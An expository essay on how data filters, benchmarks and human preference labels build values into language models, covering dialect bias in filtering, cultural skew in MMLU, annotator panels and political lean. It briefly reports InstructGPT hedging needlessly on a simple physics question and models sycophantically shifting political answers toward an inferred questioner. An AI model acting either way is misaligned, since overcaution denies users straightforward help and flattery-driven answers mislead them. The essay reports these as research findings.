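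These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they don't show how often the blocklist removes mentions of a group. Suppose the filters together flag 10 of every 1,000 sentences about one group, and the blocklist flags 8 of those 10. For a second group, the filters flag 100 of every 1,000, and the blocklist flags 50 of those 100. The blocklist's percentage would be 80% for the first group and 50% for the second, although it flags a much larger share of all sentences about the second. The result for women has some independent support. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a comparison of filters for harmful text, found that rules and classifiers of this kind removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men.

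Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and considered what harm might come from removing each one as well as from keeping it. They would have kept 88.5% of the material that the filters flagged. Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the figure for ordinary web text may well be lower. The students also disagreed with each other fairly often, with a kappa of 0.46. Some sentences advertised sex work, and the students reasoned that these advertisements could demean sex workers but that removing them could make those workers invisible.

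### African American Language in twelve corpora

Deas and colleagues searched 12 collections of training text for African American Language, using the statistical model that Sap and colleagues had applied to tweets. The table gives some of the results.

| Collection | Share of documents identified as African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb, used for the Falcon models | 0.12% |
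| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

FineWeb-Edu is a selection from FineWeb, so the last stage of filtering seems to have reduced the dialect's share about thirtyfold. RedPajama-v2, which has had relatively little filtering, has the largest share.

The accuracy of these figures depends on the model that produced them. Deas and colleagues checked the model by hiring three native speakers who had studied linguistics or computational linguistics and asking them whether texts from C4 had identifiable features of the dialect.

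| Model's estimated probability | Documents in C4 | Share the speakers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The speakers confirmed fewer than half of the texts in every confidence band, and the smallest share in the band where the model was most confident. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and names of musicians, such as Lil Wayne, and one was a passage in Hawaiian Creole. The model's developers had trained it on tweets, and Sap and colleagues also used it on tweets, so these mistakes don't show that it failed equally badly for them.

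The real shares could therefore be less than half of those in the first table. They could also be larger if the model missed many genuine examples, and nobody measured how often it did. The comparison between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu is less certain too, because a filter that removes lists of musicians' names would reduce the count without removing any text by speakers of the dialect.

The three readers thought that 51% of the filtered C4 texts with genuine features of the dialect were probably not by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-written, and others were companies' social media posts that imitated the dialect. About 12% of the documents that the model had identified in filtered C4 overlapped with hip-hop lyrics. Simply adding more text that a classifier labels as African American Language could therefore train a language model on a poor sample of how people talk.

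The study also tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality. On web pages from RedPajama-v2, 13 of the 16 gave lower scores to African American Language than to what Deas and colleagues call White Mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their model of good text, so an encyclopedia's style does not always count against a dialect.

However, the team chose pages to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.8, and the speakers had confirmed less than a third of such pages in C4. Some filters may have correctly given low scores to lists of search terms. A further test avoided this problem by using transcripts of real conversations, song lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts higher than both the lyrics and the tweets. Transcripts are rare online, so the choice of where to collect text may matter more than the choice of filter.

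The three speakers agreed well on whether a text had features of the dialect (a kappa of 0.75) and on whether a native speaker had written it (0.62). Their agreement on whether a text reinforced a stereotype was slightly worse than chance (−0.02), though this figure is very rough because each pair of speakers had only about 14 texts in common. It still weakens the study's estimate that 24.5% of the texts left in C4 after filtering reinforce stereotypes, because a different speaker might have chosen different texts.

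Deas and colleagues conclude from the disagreement that developers should involve more speakers of the dialect. That seems sensible, but it would not settle disagreements like those over the reclaimed slurs.

The speakers probably helped most by exposing a fault in the critics' own method. Researchers had used the statistical model for years to show that other people's software was biased, and its high probabilities looked like good evidence that a text was in the dialect. Three people who knew the dialect could see that many of the texts weren't. Harding could claim this as support, although the speakers also had technical training and fit the description of outsiders within.

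### What "improves" measures

Engineers have good reason to filter web text, because models trained on the filtered text score higher on their tests. Penedo and colleagues trained models identical except for their data. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and the model trained on FineWeb scored 33%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%. Filtering also saved a lot of computing. A model needed 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu to reach an MMLU score that took about 300 billion tokens of the next-best public collection.

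These gains are real, and critics who describe filtering only as exclusion tend to leave them out. But a filter that selects for school-level knowledge should be expected to help with school-level questions. Penedo and colleagues also chose the cutoff of 3 by comparing benchmark scores, and they acknowledge that they evaluated only on academic benchmarks.

They also measured how well each model predicted various kinds of text. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code, but worse than the FineWeb model on Reddit posts and on tweets in African American English. The educational filter also reduced the share of pages about business, entertainment, travel and property. The team published these results along with the data, which Longino would probably count in their favour.

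Nait Saada and colleagues, most of them researchers at Apple, tested the usual explanation for why filtering with a classifier raises benchmark scores, which is that the selected pages resemble the good texts. If so, a model trained on those pages should become better at predicting the good texts. They trained small models on increasingly selective portions of a web collection. Accuracy on the school science questions generally rose, but with most choices of good texts, the models trained on the strictest selections became worse at predicting those texts. With two of the choices, they did worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

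The scoring formula helps explain this. A strict filter selects pages that are rare on the web, and these resemble only some of the good texts. Those texts happened to be closer to the benchmark questions. When the researchers used questions from the science test as their good texts, scores on that test were the highest.

They also checked whether the filter's scores measure general quality. If a scale does, a model trained on better text should also cope better with worse text. This mostly held when they made text worse by shuffling its words, but not for the filter's scores. They conclude that people should see this kind of filtering only as a way to align a model better with its evaluations, and that it is mainly useful for removing bad data on a large scale. Few critics would object to that use; the argument is about pages that are neither junk nor much like a textbook.

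In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the same information. Average scores rose on all three educational classifiers they tested, and between 5% and 7% of the documents, depending on the classifier, went from failing to passing. An explanation of how to fix a tap teaches the same thing whether it is written plainly or in the style of Wikipedia, although a defender of the classifiers could say that clear organisation is part of what makes a text educational, and that some of the rewritten versions deserved their higher scores.

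The two researchers also asked people to rate 100 of the documents using the same instructions as the language model. The human scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's on the five-point scale. The researchers picked documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so this average is not a fair estimate for ordinary pages. Still, the small classifier's accuracy would not have shown the gap, because its makers measured accuracy against the language model's ratings.

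### What outsiders can check

All of these studies depend on developers who published their filters or described them well enough to copy. Penedo and colleagues write that companies often treat how they choose training data as "closely guarded trade secrets", and that even some models with public parameters have undisclosed training data. Deas and colleagues could not examine the collections behind GPT-4o or Llama 3. The overview *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the origins of training data as often opaque. The audits are therefore strong evidence about some public filters but much weaker evidence about private ones, which could be better or worse.

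Developers who publish also vary in how much they disclose. *MiniCPM4* (2025), on a model small enough to run on personal devices, lists the kinds of text its makers used as examples of good text, including educational materials and imitation textbooks written by a language model. Readers can guess from this list which pages the filter might exclude, but they can't measure the effect.

Some developers no longer rate web pages for overall quality. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that the FineWeb-Edu classifier did not carry over well to Portuguese. In early tests, language models also rated pages inconsistently when asked about overall quality, which the paper calls "inherently ambiguous". The developers instead trained separate classifiers of their own for educational, scientific and toxic content, so anyone who uses the collection can see how a page scored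 on each and decide whether that matters.

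## Benchmarks for language models

Developers often choose between filters by training a small model on the text each filter selects and comparing the models' benchmark scores. The questions in a benchmark therefore influence which web pages later models learn from.

Benchmark makers who want a single score have to decide which tasks to include and how much each one counts. Suppose one model scores 90% on law exams and 50% on spotting abusive messages, while another scores 70% and 75%. If the two tasks count equally, the second model wins by 72.5 to 70. If exams count three times as much, the first wins by 80 to 71.25. Both averages are correct, but the winner depends on how much the makers decided exams matter compared with spotting abuse, and people who look at the leaderboard see only the final scores.

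### The comparison with IQ tests

*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) compares machine-learning benchmarks with IQ tests, drawing on Elizabeth Anderson's work on IQ research. Both use scores on standard tasks to rank the people or models that take them, and both concern intelligence. Philosophers call intelligence a "thick" concept because the word describes and evaluates at once. "Open-minded", for example, describes how someone handles evidence and also praises them for it. Anyone who builds a test of such a quality has to decide what deserves the praise.

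Some IQ researchers have tried to avoid this decision by using statistics. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed estimating the common factor behind these results, known as *g*. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* doesn't determine which narrower abilities to test, and that researchers have long worried that it varies with the set of tasks. SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, has a similar problem. It was designed to measure progress towards general-purpose language understanding, but its overall score is an average over eight tasks, so the score depends on which tasks its makers picked.

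By contrast, a later benchmark, HELM, included a task on detecting toxic language, and its makers acknowledged that their selection was incomplete and open to dispute. These insiders had noticed the choice and discussed it openly, which is evidence against treating every value in a benchmark as a shared assumption.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also find values in the standards for judging whether a test works. IQ researchers often defend their tests by showing that scores predict health, education and success at work, outcomes they chose because people care about them. Benchmark makers similarly have to decide which uses outside the dataset a good score should predict success in. Many don't make this decision and check only that a model does well on unseen questions from the same dataset.

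Their last concern is that a test can help make its own results come true. If a school gives more teaching to pupils with high IQ scores, those pupils will probably do better later, and the test will look more accurate than it was. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, involve matching sequences of text. This may have favoured transformers, the design behind today's language models, and drawn money and effort away from other designs. Nobody knows how well those designs would have done with the same investment.

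Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li keep a limited role for neutrality. They hold that once researchers have chosen their tasks and standards, only evidence should determine the results. This view is close to what Hugh Lacey calls impartiality, and many defenders of the value-free ideal could accept it.

### MMLU and the questions that depend on culture

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a 2020 benchmark with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Developers have widely used its score to summarize what a model knows. They have also translated the questions to test models in other languages, which assumes that the same knowledge is worth testing everywhere. A model tested in Yoruba still has to answer questions about American history and American accounting.

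In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) asked 200 professional and community annotators to mark questions whose correct answer required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect of English. They took 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and at least three people read each one. A mark counted if at least half of a question's annotators had chosen it. By this rule, 792 questions were "culturally sensitive" and the other 2,058 were "culturally agnostic".

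| Group of questions | Share |
|---|---|
| Culturally sensitive, all subjects | 28% |
| Culturally sensitive, humanities | 68% |
| Culturally sensitive, science and mathematics | about 3% |
| Western, among questions tied to one culture | 86.5% |
| About the United States, among questions tied to Western culture | 73.9% |
| About North America or Europe, among questions tied to one region | 84.9% |

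A question can be culturally sensitive without being biased. Annotators marked every sampled question about world religions as culturally sensitive, but a test for worldwide use should surely contain some of those. The last three rows give stronger evidence of a shared assumption, because they show whose culture and geography the questions cover. In one subject, Moral Scenarios, any reader could see the assumption, because the instructions ask about moral standards in the United States.

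The "agnostic" label may also be unreliable. Annotators agreed closely on most subjects, but they could have shared an assumption about what is universal. For example, they marked none of the sampled questions on clinical knowledge as sensitive, although recommended treatments can differ between countries.

Singh and colleagues then tested 14 models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ranked the models on all 2,850 questions and checked how the ranking changed when they used only one group of questions. The table gives averages across languages.

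| Change from the full ranking | Agnostic questions | Sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Models that changed rank | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| Places moved in total | 3.7 | 7.3 |

Rankings change more on the sensitive questions, and Singh and colleagues treat this as a sign that culture distorts the rankings. Much of this pattern would appear whatever the questions were about, because the sensitive group is smaller. A model's overall score is the average of its scores on the two groups, weighted by size, and the agnostic group is 2.6 times as large. If a model scores 70% overall and 71% on the agnostic questions, it must score 67.4% on the sensitive ones. Its score on the smaller group is always 2.6 times as far from its overall score as its score on the larger one, so rankings based on the smaller group will tend to change more.

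The groups also differ in subject matter. Humanities questions make up 56% of the sensitive group and 10% of the agnostic group, so a model good at philosophy but weak at physics would do better on the sensitive questions even if culture made no difference. A better test would compare the sensitive questions with equally large sets of agnostic questions from the same subjects, but it would be hard to build because some subjects have almost no agnostic questions.

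The shares are therefore better evidence than the rankings. They support the recommendation by Singh and colleagues that developers report the two scores separately.

Most of the people who exposed the assumption were AI researchers at institutions in countries as varied as Singapore, South Korea, Argentina and Switzerland. Longino could reasonably count them as the diverse insiders her theory requires. Translation probably also helped, because a question about American law that looks ordinary in English seems rather odd in Yoruba.

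### How benchmarks choose their own training text

Developers use benchmarks to select training data as well as to compare finished models, which increases the harm a narrow benchmark can do. Two public projects describe how they used benchmarks to select data.

For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues compared small models on eight benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, CommonSense QA, OpenBook QA, PIQA, SIQA and WinoGrande. They picked tests on which small models beat guessing, improved steadily during training and scored about the same when trained on different samples of the same data. These criteria are sensible, but they don't establish that the tasks matter. When the older C4 collection did better on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, the team tried C4's rules and adopted most of them. They then devised 16 new rules and kept the three that improved the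 average score most.

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) turned the curation of training data into a competition called DCLM. Participants select text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens, train a model by a fixed recipe and test it on 53 tasks. The three main measures are the MMLU score, the average over 22 of the tasks and the average over all 53. Before averaging, the organisers correct each task's score for chance, as Cohen's kappa does for agreement. This accounts for lucky guesses, but it doesn't correct for a poor choice of tasks.

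Li and colleagues also used these scores to build their own filter. They trained classifiers on different examples of good text. For each classifier, they kept the tenth of web pages it ranked highest and trained a model on those pages.

| Examples of good text | Average over 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, and Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| A mixture like the one used for GPT-3 | 37.5 | 24.4% |
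| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0% |

The winning examples mostly consist of requests and replies, as do many benchmark tasks, which may be part of the reason they won.

The team also checked whether people could recognise useful text. Sixteen AI graduate students and professors judged 499 web pages, with three judgments per page. The filter that matched their judgments best produced a model that scored about 28.5 on the 22 tasks, while several filters that matched them less well produced models that scored above 31. Li and colleagues concluded that human intuition may not reliably identify the most useful pages. That is fair if "useful" means useful for those tasks, and the instructions encouraged even these judges to look at the list of tasks first. But a team that always prefers the benchmark when readers disagree with it can't learn from readers that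 the benchmark is too narrow.

Suppose nobody on a team thinks about tenants' disputes in Lagos. The benchmarks contain no questions about them, so a filter can discard every page on the subject without lowering a score. The team sees scores rise, calls the remaining text high quality and publishes it. Other teams then try to build datasets that score higher on the same benchmarks. Every measurement is correct, but the scores now appear to support the original omission.

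This doesn't require models to have seen the test questions. When Li and colleagues removed training passages that overlapped with MMLU, the model's score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study carried out largely at Apple, argues that data selection already aims at benchmarks, because researchers keep adjusting their methods until scores improve. To test the effect of aiming at a benchmark openly, the researchers ranked web pages by their similarity to its practice questions and trained a model on the top tenth. A model trained on pages that resembled MMLU's questions scored 53.0% on MMLU, while one trained on pages that resembled HellaSwag's scored 28.7% on the same test, where guessing would score about 25%.

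They also compared pages chosen to resemble ten standard benchmarks with pages chosen to resemble 39 others.

| How the pages were chosen | Score on the ten standard benchmarks | Score on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similarity to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM's filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The method that came first on the standard benchmarks came last on the others. All three methods agreed on only 19% of the pages in their top tenths, so they had not converged on a single body of good text. But the pages chosen for the 39 benchmarks also produced a model that did well on the ten, which suggests that a wide enough range of tests selects for some general quality.

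Benchmarks can also help researchers find their own mistakes. Penedo and colleagues had assumed that removing duplicate pages across all their snapshots of the web would help. Scores barely improved, so they examined an old snapshot and found more advertisements and lists of keywords in the text they had kept than in the text they had removed. The scores revealed this mistake because it affected performance on the tested tasks, which the missing pages about Lagos did not.

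The strongest models of late 2026 score too high on MMLU for it to distinguish them well. But the small models that researchers train to compare datasets still get many questions wrong; the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, for instance, scored 37%. A test can therefore influence what text people select long after it has stopped being useful for ranking the best models.

Recent work on filters still relies on these tests. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) compares a new educational filter with FineWeb-Edu on nine tests, including versions of MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag and a newer test on teaching. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) uses the FineWeb-Edu classifier as one of its methods for selecting data. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) also applies an educational filter, in this case to Arabic web text, and evaluates it on ten tasks, some of them Arabic versions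 of the same English benchmarks.

### What the web contains and what benchmarks test

In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) looked for subjects that appear on the web but not in benchmarks. They began with 30.9 billion documents from FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2, and used web addresses to link about a quarter of them to a country. They then sorted topics from these pages and from 277 benchmarks about culture into 14 kinds of cultural content, such as knowledge, values and social relations.

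The 19 world regions and 14 kinds of content make 266 combinations. The web collection had at least 50 documents for each, but 56 of them (21%) had no benchmark. The gaps were largest in the Caribbean, where 11 of the 14 kinds of content had no benchmark, and in Central America, where 10 had none.

In a finer comparison of each language in each country, 63.9% of the combinations had web text but no benchmark, and 7.7% had neither. The gaps also affect large languages. British English, with 1.33 billion documents, had no benchmark for 8 of the 14 kinds of content.

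The labels are unreliable, though. Two people who sorted a sample of 100 topics agreed with a kappa of only 0.25. They settled on an answer for 85 of the topics, and the automatic labels matched it just 22.4% of the time. The regional totals held up when the researchers randomly changed labels at about this error rate, but 50 documents out of billions is a very low threshold. An earlier version of the analysis also found no web text for some regions, including the whole Caribbean, because it used only a small sample of the English pages. Al Ghussin and colleagues sensibly call their cultural analysis exploratory.

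The audit covers text before any educational filter, so it can't show what FineWeb-Edu discarded. It suggests that a lack of web pages doesn't fully explain the missing questions. More cultural benchmarks would help people evaluate models, but they would change the training text only if developers also used them when choosing a filter.

### The case for common benchmarks

Without shared tests, researchers would struggle to tell whether a new method was better or its inventors had just chosen easier data. *Datasets* describes how Charles Wayne, a manager at the American defence research agency DARPA, introduced common speech datasets in the 1980s, when funders distrusted AI because its researchers had promised too much. Researchers at first objected to being tested twice a year, but they later began testing themselves every hour, and funders could see whether they were improving. A shared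 test can also show the value of a neglected idea. By 1998, researchers had proposed using a technique called matrix factorisation to recommend films, but its advantages became clear only during the Netflix Prize, a public competition that started in 2006.

Rankings also often carry over to new data. Every model did worse on ImageNet's rebuilt test set, but their ranking stayed mostly the same. A later study found similar stability across many other datasets. Someone choosing between two image classifiers can therefore learn a lot from a benchmark, even if its exact percentages mean little on other data.

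This defence works best when the new data come from much the same task. The rebuilt test set kept ImageNet's old categories. DCLM's rankings held up well when Li and colleagues moved from small models to larger ones, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.98, but the tasks were still the same. When the Apple study switched from ten benchmarks to 39 different ones, the best of the three selection methods became the worst. A team could therefore keep the advantages of common tests by continuing to use them for comparison, and check its filter on separate tasks that weren't used to choose it.

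## Human judgments used to align language models

Unlike benchmark questions, most of the things people ask a chatbot have no answer key. Nobody can look up the correct reply to someone who has just lost a parent. Developers therefore show people several replies, ask which they prefer, and use these preference data to train the model.

### From a choice to a training signal

The usual method has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, which gives any reply a score, and then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. To connect scores with choices, Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, build on a standard formula. If two replies have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that a person prefers the first is

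1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*))

If 73 of 100 people prefer the first reply, training pushes the gap between the two replies' scores towards ln(73/27), or about 1. The gap is the same whether the other 27 people chose carelessly or were exactly the religious people in the sample. In the second stage, the language model learns to produce high-scoring replies, so it will tend to give everyone the first reply.

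Parappan and Henao's method can score the same reply differently for each group of people. They form the groups from annotators' written explanations, from a list of human values used in psychology, or from facts such as age and ethnicity. This preserves disagreement between groups, but a developer still has to choose the groups and decide whose score to use when a stranger asks a question.

### The forty contractors

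*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, to rank four to nine replies to each request. The researchers called this group "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the models or be affected by them. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but the data rarely showed where they disagreed because, to save money, the researchers had only one person judge most comparisons.

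The researchers acknowledged their own influence. They wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also selected contractors partly for agreement with the researchers' own labels, with a rough cutoff of 75%. Someone who consistently ranked replies differently from the researchers would have had little chance of being hired, so the contractors' agreement with one another partly reflects how OpenAI chose them.

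The researchers told contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters, and they suspected that this instruction was partly why the model learned to hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

### Recording who preferred what

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) links each judgment to a profile of the person who made it. In late 2023 the researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the replies on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked for some conversations about values and controversies, but they let participants choose the topics and didn't tell them what a good reply was.

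Models' rankings varied with who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and the small model Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among raters in Africa. But rankings also varied a lot between random samples of 100 people, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated a developer's choice of panel. They repeatedly drew 100 people from the American sample, let them pick a favourite model, and checked how much other Americans liked it. Panels of men tended to choose models that the whole sample liked less than the models representative panels chose. Panels of white people did better than representative panels for the population as a whole but worse for people who weren't white, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panel. When people compared even the most popular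 model with up to three others, it was their first choice only 45% of the time.

Even a varied panel can only choose among the replies it is shown. If every reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" is secular, the data can't show that some people wanted one that drew on their faith. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), a study led from Meta, tested how often this happens. It surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four replies to each of 20 everyday requests.

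Most of the replies varied along one of two scales from research on world values, either from traditional and religious values to secular ones or from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. In every country, people's choices were spread widely along both scales. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all their replies fell at the secular and autonomous ends, in a region that covered only 41% of people's scores.

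That percentage probably overstates the gap. If the requests were split evenly between the scales, each person's position on a scale depended on about seven choices. Even people who picked at random among the three specially prepared replies would have differed, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The main analysis also left out every choice of the fourth reply, an ordinary one from Meta's Llama, although those choices suggest people liked what models already say. But chance can't explain why all 21 models leaned the same way.

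Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model for diverse replies can widen the range of values they express. When they sampled four replies in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. When they asked the model for four replies that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English, made by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so other researchers can see how opinions divide.

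Insiders exposed this assumption with a technique borrowed from survey research, where pollsters have long known that the options on a form affect the results. Their remedy still relies on a language model's interpretation of "diverse values". However, annotators explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons, and could have used those explanations to mention something that all four replies lacked.

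### Asking annotators to reflect

When Arzberger and colleagues asked 30 crowdworkers to reflect on their judgments of fairness, some changed their minds. One worker called a job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual people. The same worker objected that an advertisement for luxury beauty products excluded poorer people, but tagged the objection "gender", which suggests that the tags are a poor substitute for the explanations.

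The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much reflection changes labels in general. Arzberger and colleagues also acknowledge that some workers avoided the questions or gave performative answers, that they tested only fairness, and that nearly everyone spoke English. They had excluded two people whose Spanish answers they couldn't reliably interpret.

*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) did use a comparison group. Its procedure, AXLE, comes before labelling. Annotators read about a public dispute, such as a town hall meeting over housing for migrants, and discuss it with a chatbot that asks about their lives. A language model then turns the conversation into a short first-person account, which the annotators can consult while labelling. Sixty people went through this and 44 didn't. Everyone then labelled ten posts from a set of 30 ambiguous ones about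 immigration, religion and gender.

| Measure | Without AXLE (44 people) | With AXLE (60 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the annotator's identity or experience, from 1 to 5 | 2.94 | 3.35 |
| Harmfulness, from 1 to 5 | 2.78 | 3.12 |
| Judgments of "clearly harmful" | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Annotators' reasons changed more than their labels did. In a sample of 240 explanations, the share that relied on the annotator's own experience, group membership or knowledge of how such phrases are used rose from 21% to 51%. The increase was larger among people whom the researchers had not recruited for their experience of the topic. Some of them drew on their class or the region where they grew up to judge posts about gender.

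Munir and colleagues call the study preliminary. They had software generate the posts and kept those where an annotator's background was most likely to matter, so they expect smaller effects on ordinary posts. All the participants lived in the United States or Canada. Annotators may also have followed the language model's account of their lives instead of their own.

People may also have found more harm because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Munir and colleagues reply that this would have made the labels converge, whereas agreement fell. That reply isn't quite convincing, since some people respond more than others to what they think researchers want, which could raise both the average and the spread. The results also don't show which set of labels is better.

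### What annotators can't change

This kind of reflection can reveal an assumption made by the people who wrote the task only if an annotator happens to object to it and the researchers treat the objection as a comment on the task. Annotators in both studies could object in their written explanations, but the researchers mainly analysed those explanations to learn about the annotators.

Arzberger and colleagues chose fairness as the value, defined it, and wrote both advertisements to contain signs of gender discrimination. The AXLE researchers accepted a post only if it both sounded like a policy concern or cultural comment and borrowed its framing from communities hostile to some group. An annotator who saw only a reasonable worry about immigration could label the post harmless. The researchers would then record the label as one more reading of the post, without changing their rule for choosing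 posts.

Both studies also left political belief off their lists of what might matter about a person. AXLE's chatbot steered conversations towards seven areas of life, including race, class, language and disability, and Arzberger and colleagues suggested 11 aspects of identity. Workers in the earlier study could add their own entries, and one added feminism. The omission is odd because research on toxicity labels had already found that beliefs can matter more than race.

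A more direct test would give the same annotators different instructions. The InstructGPT researchers wrote in 2022 that the effect of different instructions needed more study. Two teams with opposed politics could each write a guide to good replies, and the annotators could apply both. Any consistent difference in the labels would then come from the guides.

Participants can also choose the problem themselves. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026), 12 researchers kept diaries of unsatisfactory replies from language models they used in their work, then met to discuss which values were at stake. This is closer to Harding's advice, since participants recorded their complaints before anyone categorised them. But the organisers recruited participants through their own academic networks, so most were not really outsiders.

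### The charge that the shared values are progressive

Many conservatives say that AI developers share progressive values and build them into their models, perhaps without noticing. This criticism has the same structure as Harding's complaint about sexist science, but it concerns different shared values.

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used language models of three sizes and four datasets of supposedly plain facts, such as school science, after removing the few examples that mentioned politics. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view of one topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size. The lean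 was strong on labour unions, and weaker or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

The lean alone doesn't establish either that the facts favour the left or that the datasets are biased. Whether unions deserve support is partly a question of values, which science questions can't settle. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made one side sound better. Fulay and colleagues left the cause open after checking whether simple word patterns explained the lean. These patterns probably explained it for only one of the datasets.

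*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on two language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, had different values, and that differences persisted when the researchers trained both on identical preference data. The study concerns values in general, not political parties, but it suggests that some of a reward model's outlook comes from the underlying model's pretraining text. Contractors may therefore be blamed for biases that come partly from the web or from the filters applied to it.

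More recent tests of finished models also mostly find a left lean. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models scored on the liberal side, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, did not differ significantly from the centre. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found a left lean in six models on three different measures, but the models moved to the right when the person asking was a conservative Republican, and those that leaned furthest left moved most. Such tests may therefore partly measure how models adjust to whoever appears to be asking. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) cautions that a lean among larger models doesn't prove that every model has a stable ideology.

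The political lean a model shows also depends on the task. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles to summarise. Most of the models over-represented right-leaning content, which made up 66% of one Gemma model's output instead of a third. Critics on the left could cite this result, just as those on the right cite the questionnaires.

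Every such test depends on a definition of neutrality, such as the midpoint of a questionnaire or equal shares of a summary. AI companies have tended to define neutrality by how a model treats people. In a test that OpenAI published in 2025, a model shows bias if it presents political opinions as its own, covers one side more fully or refuses political questions without good reason. Anthropic's test, from the same year, compares the quality of a model's replies to requests for the same help with opposing positions. These standards are sensible for a product with users of every party, but someone at the company still has to pick the topics and decide which positions count as the two sides.

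### The American rules on neutrality

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means the model must be nonpartisan, and developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

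The order also includes a position on what counts as ideology. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), it names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of the agendas it excludes. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that the order describes these principles as suppressing or distorting facts.

The detailed requirements are in a December 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Its language is drier. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that the word "woke" appears only in the title of the order. Agencies must:

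- write the two principles into new contracts for language models, and into existing ones where practicable;
- obtain the vendor's usage policy, documentation about the model, system or data, user guides and a way to send feedback;
- give their own staff a way to report outputs that break the principles.

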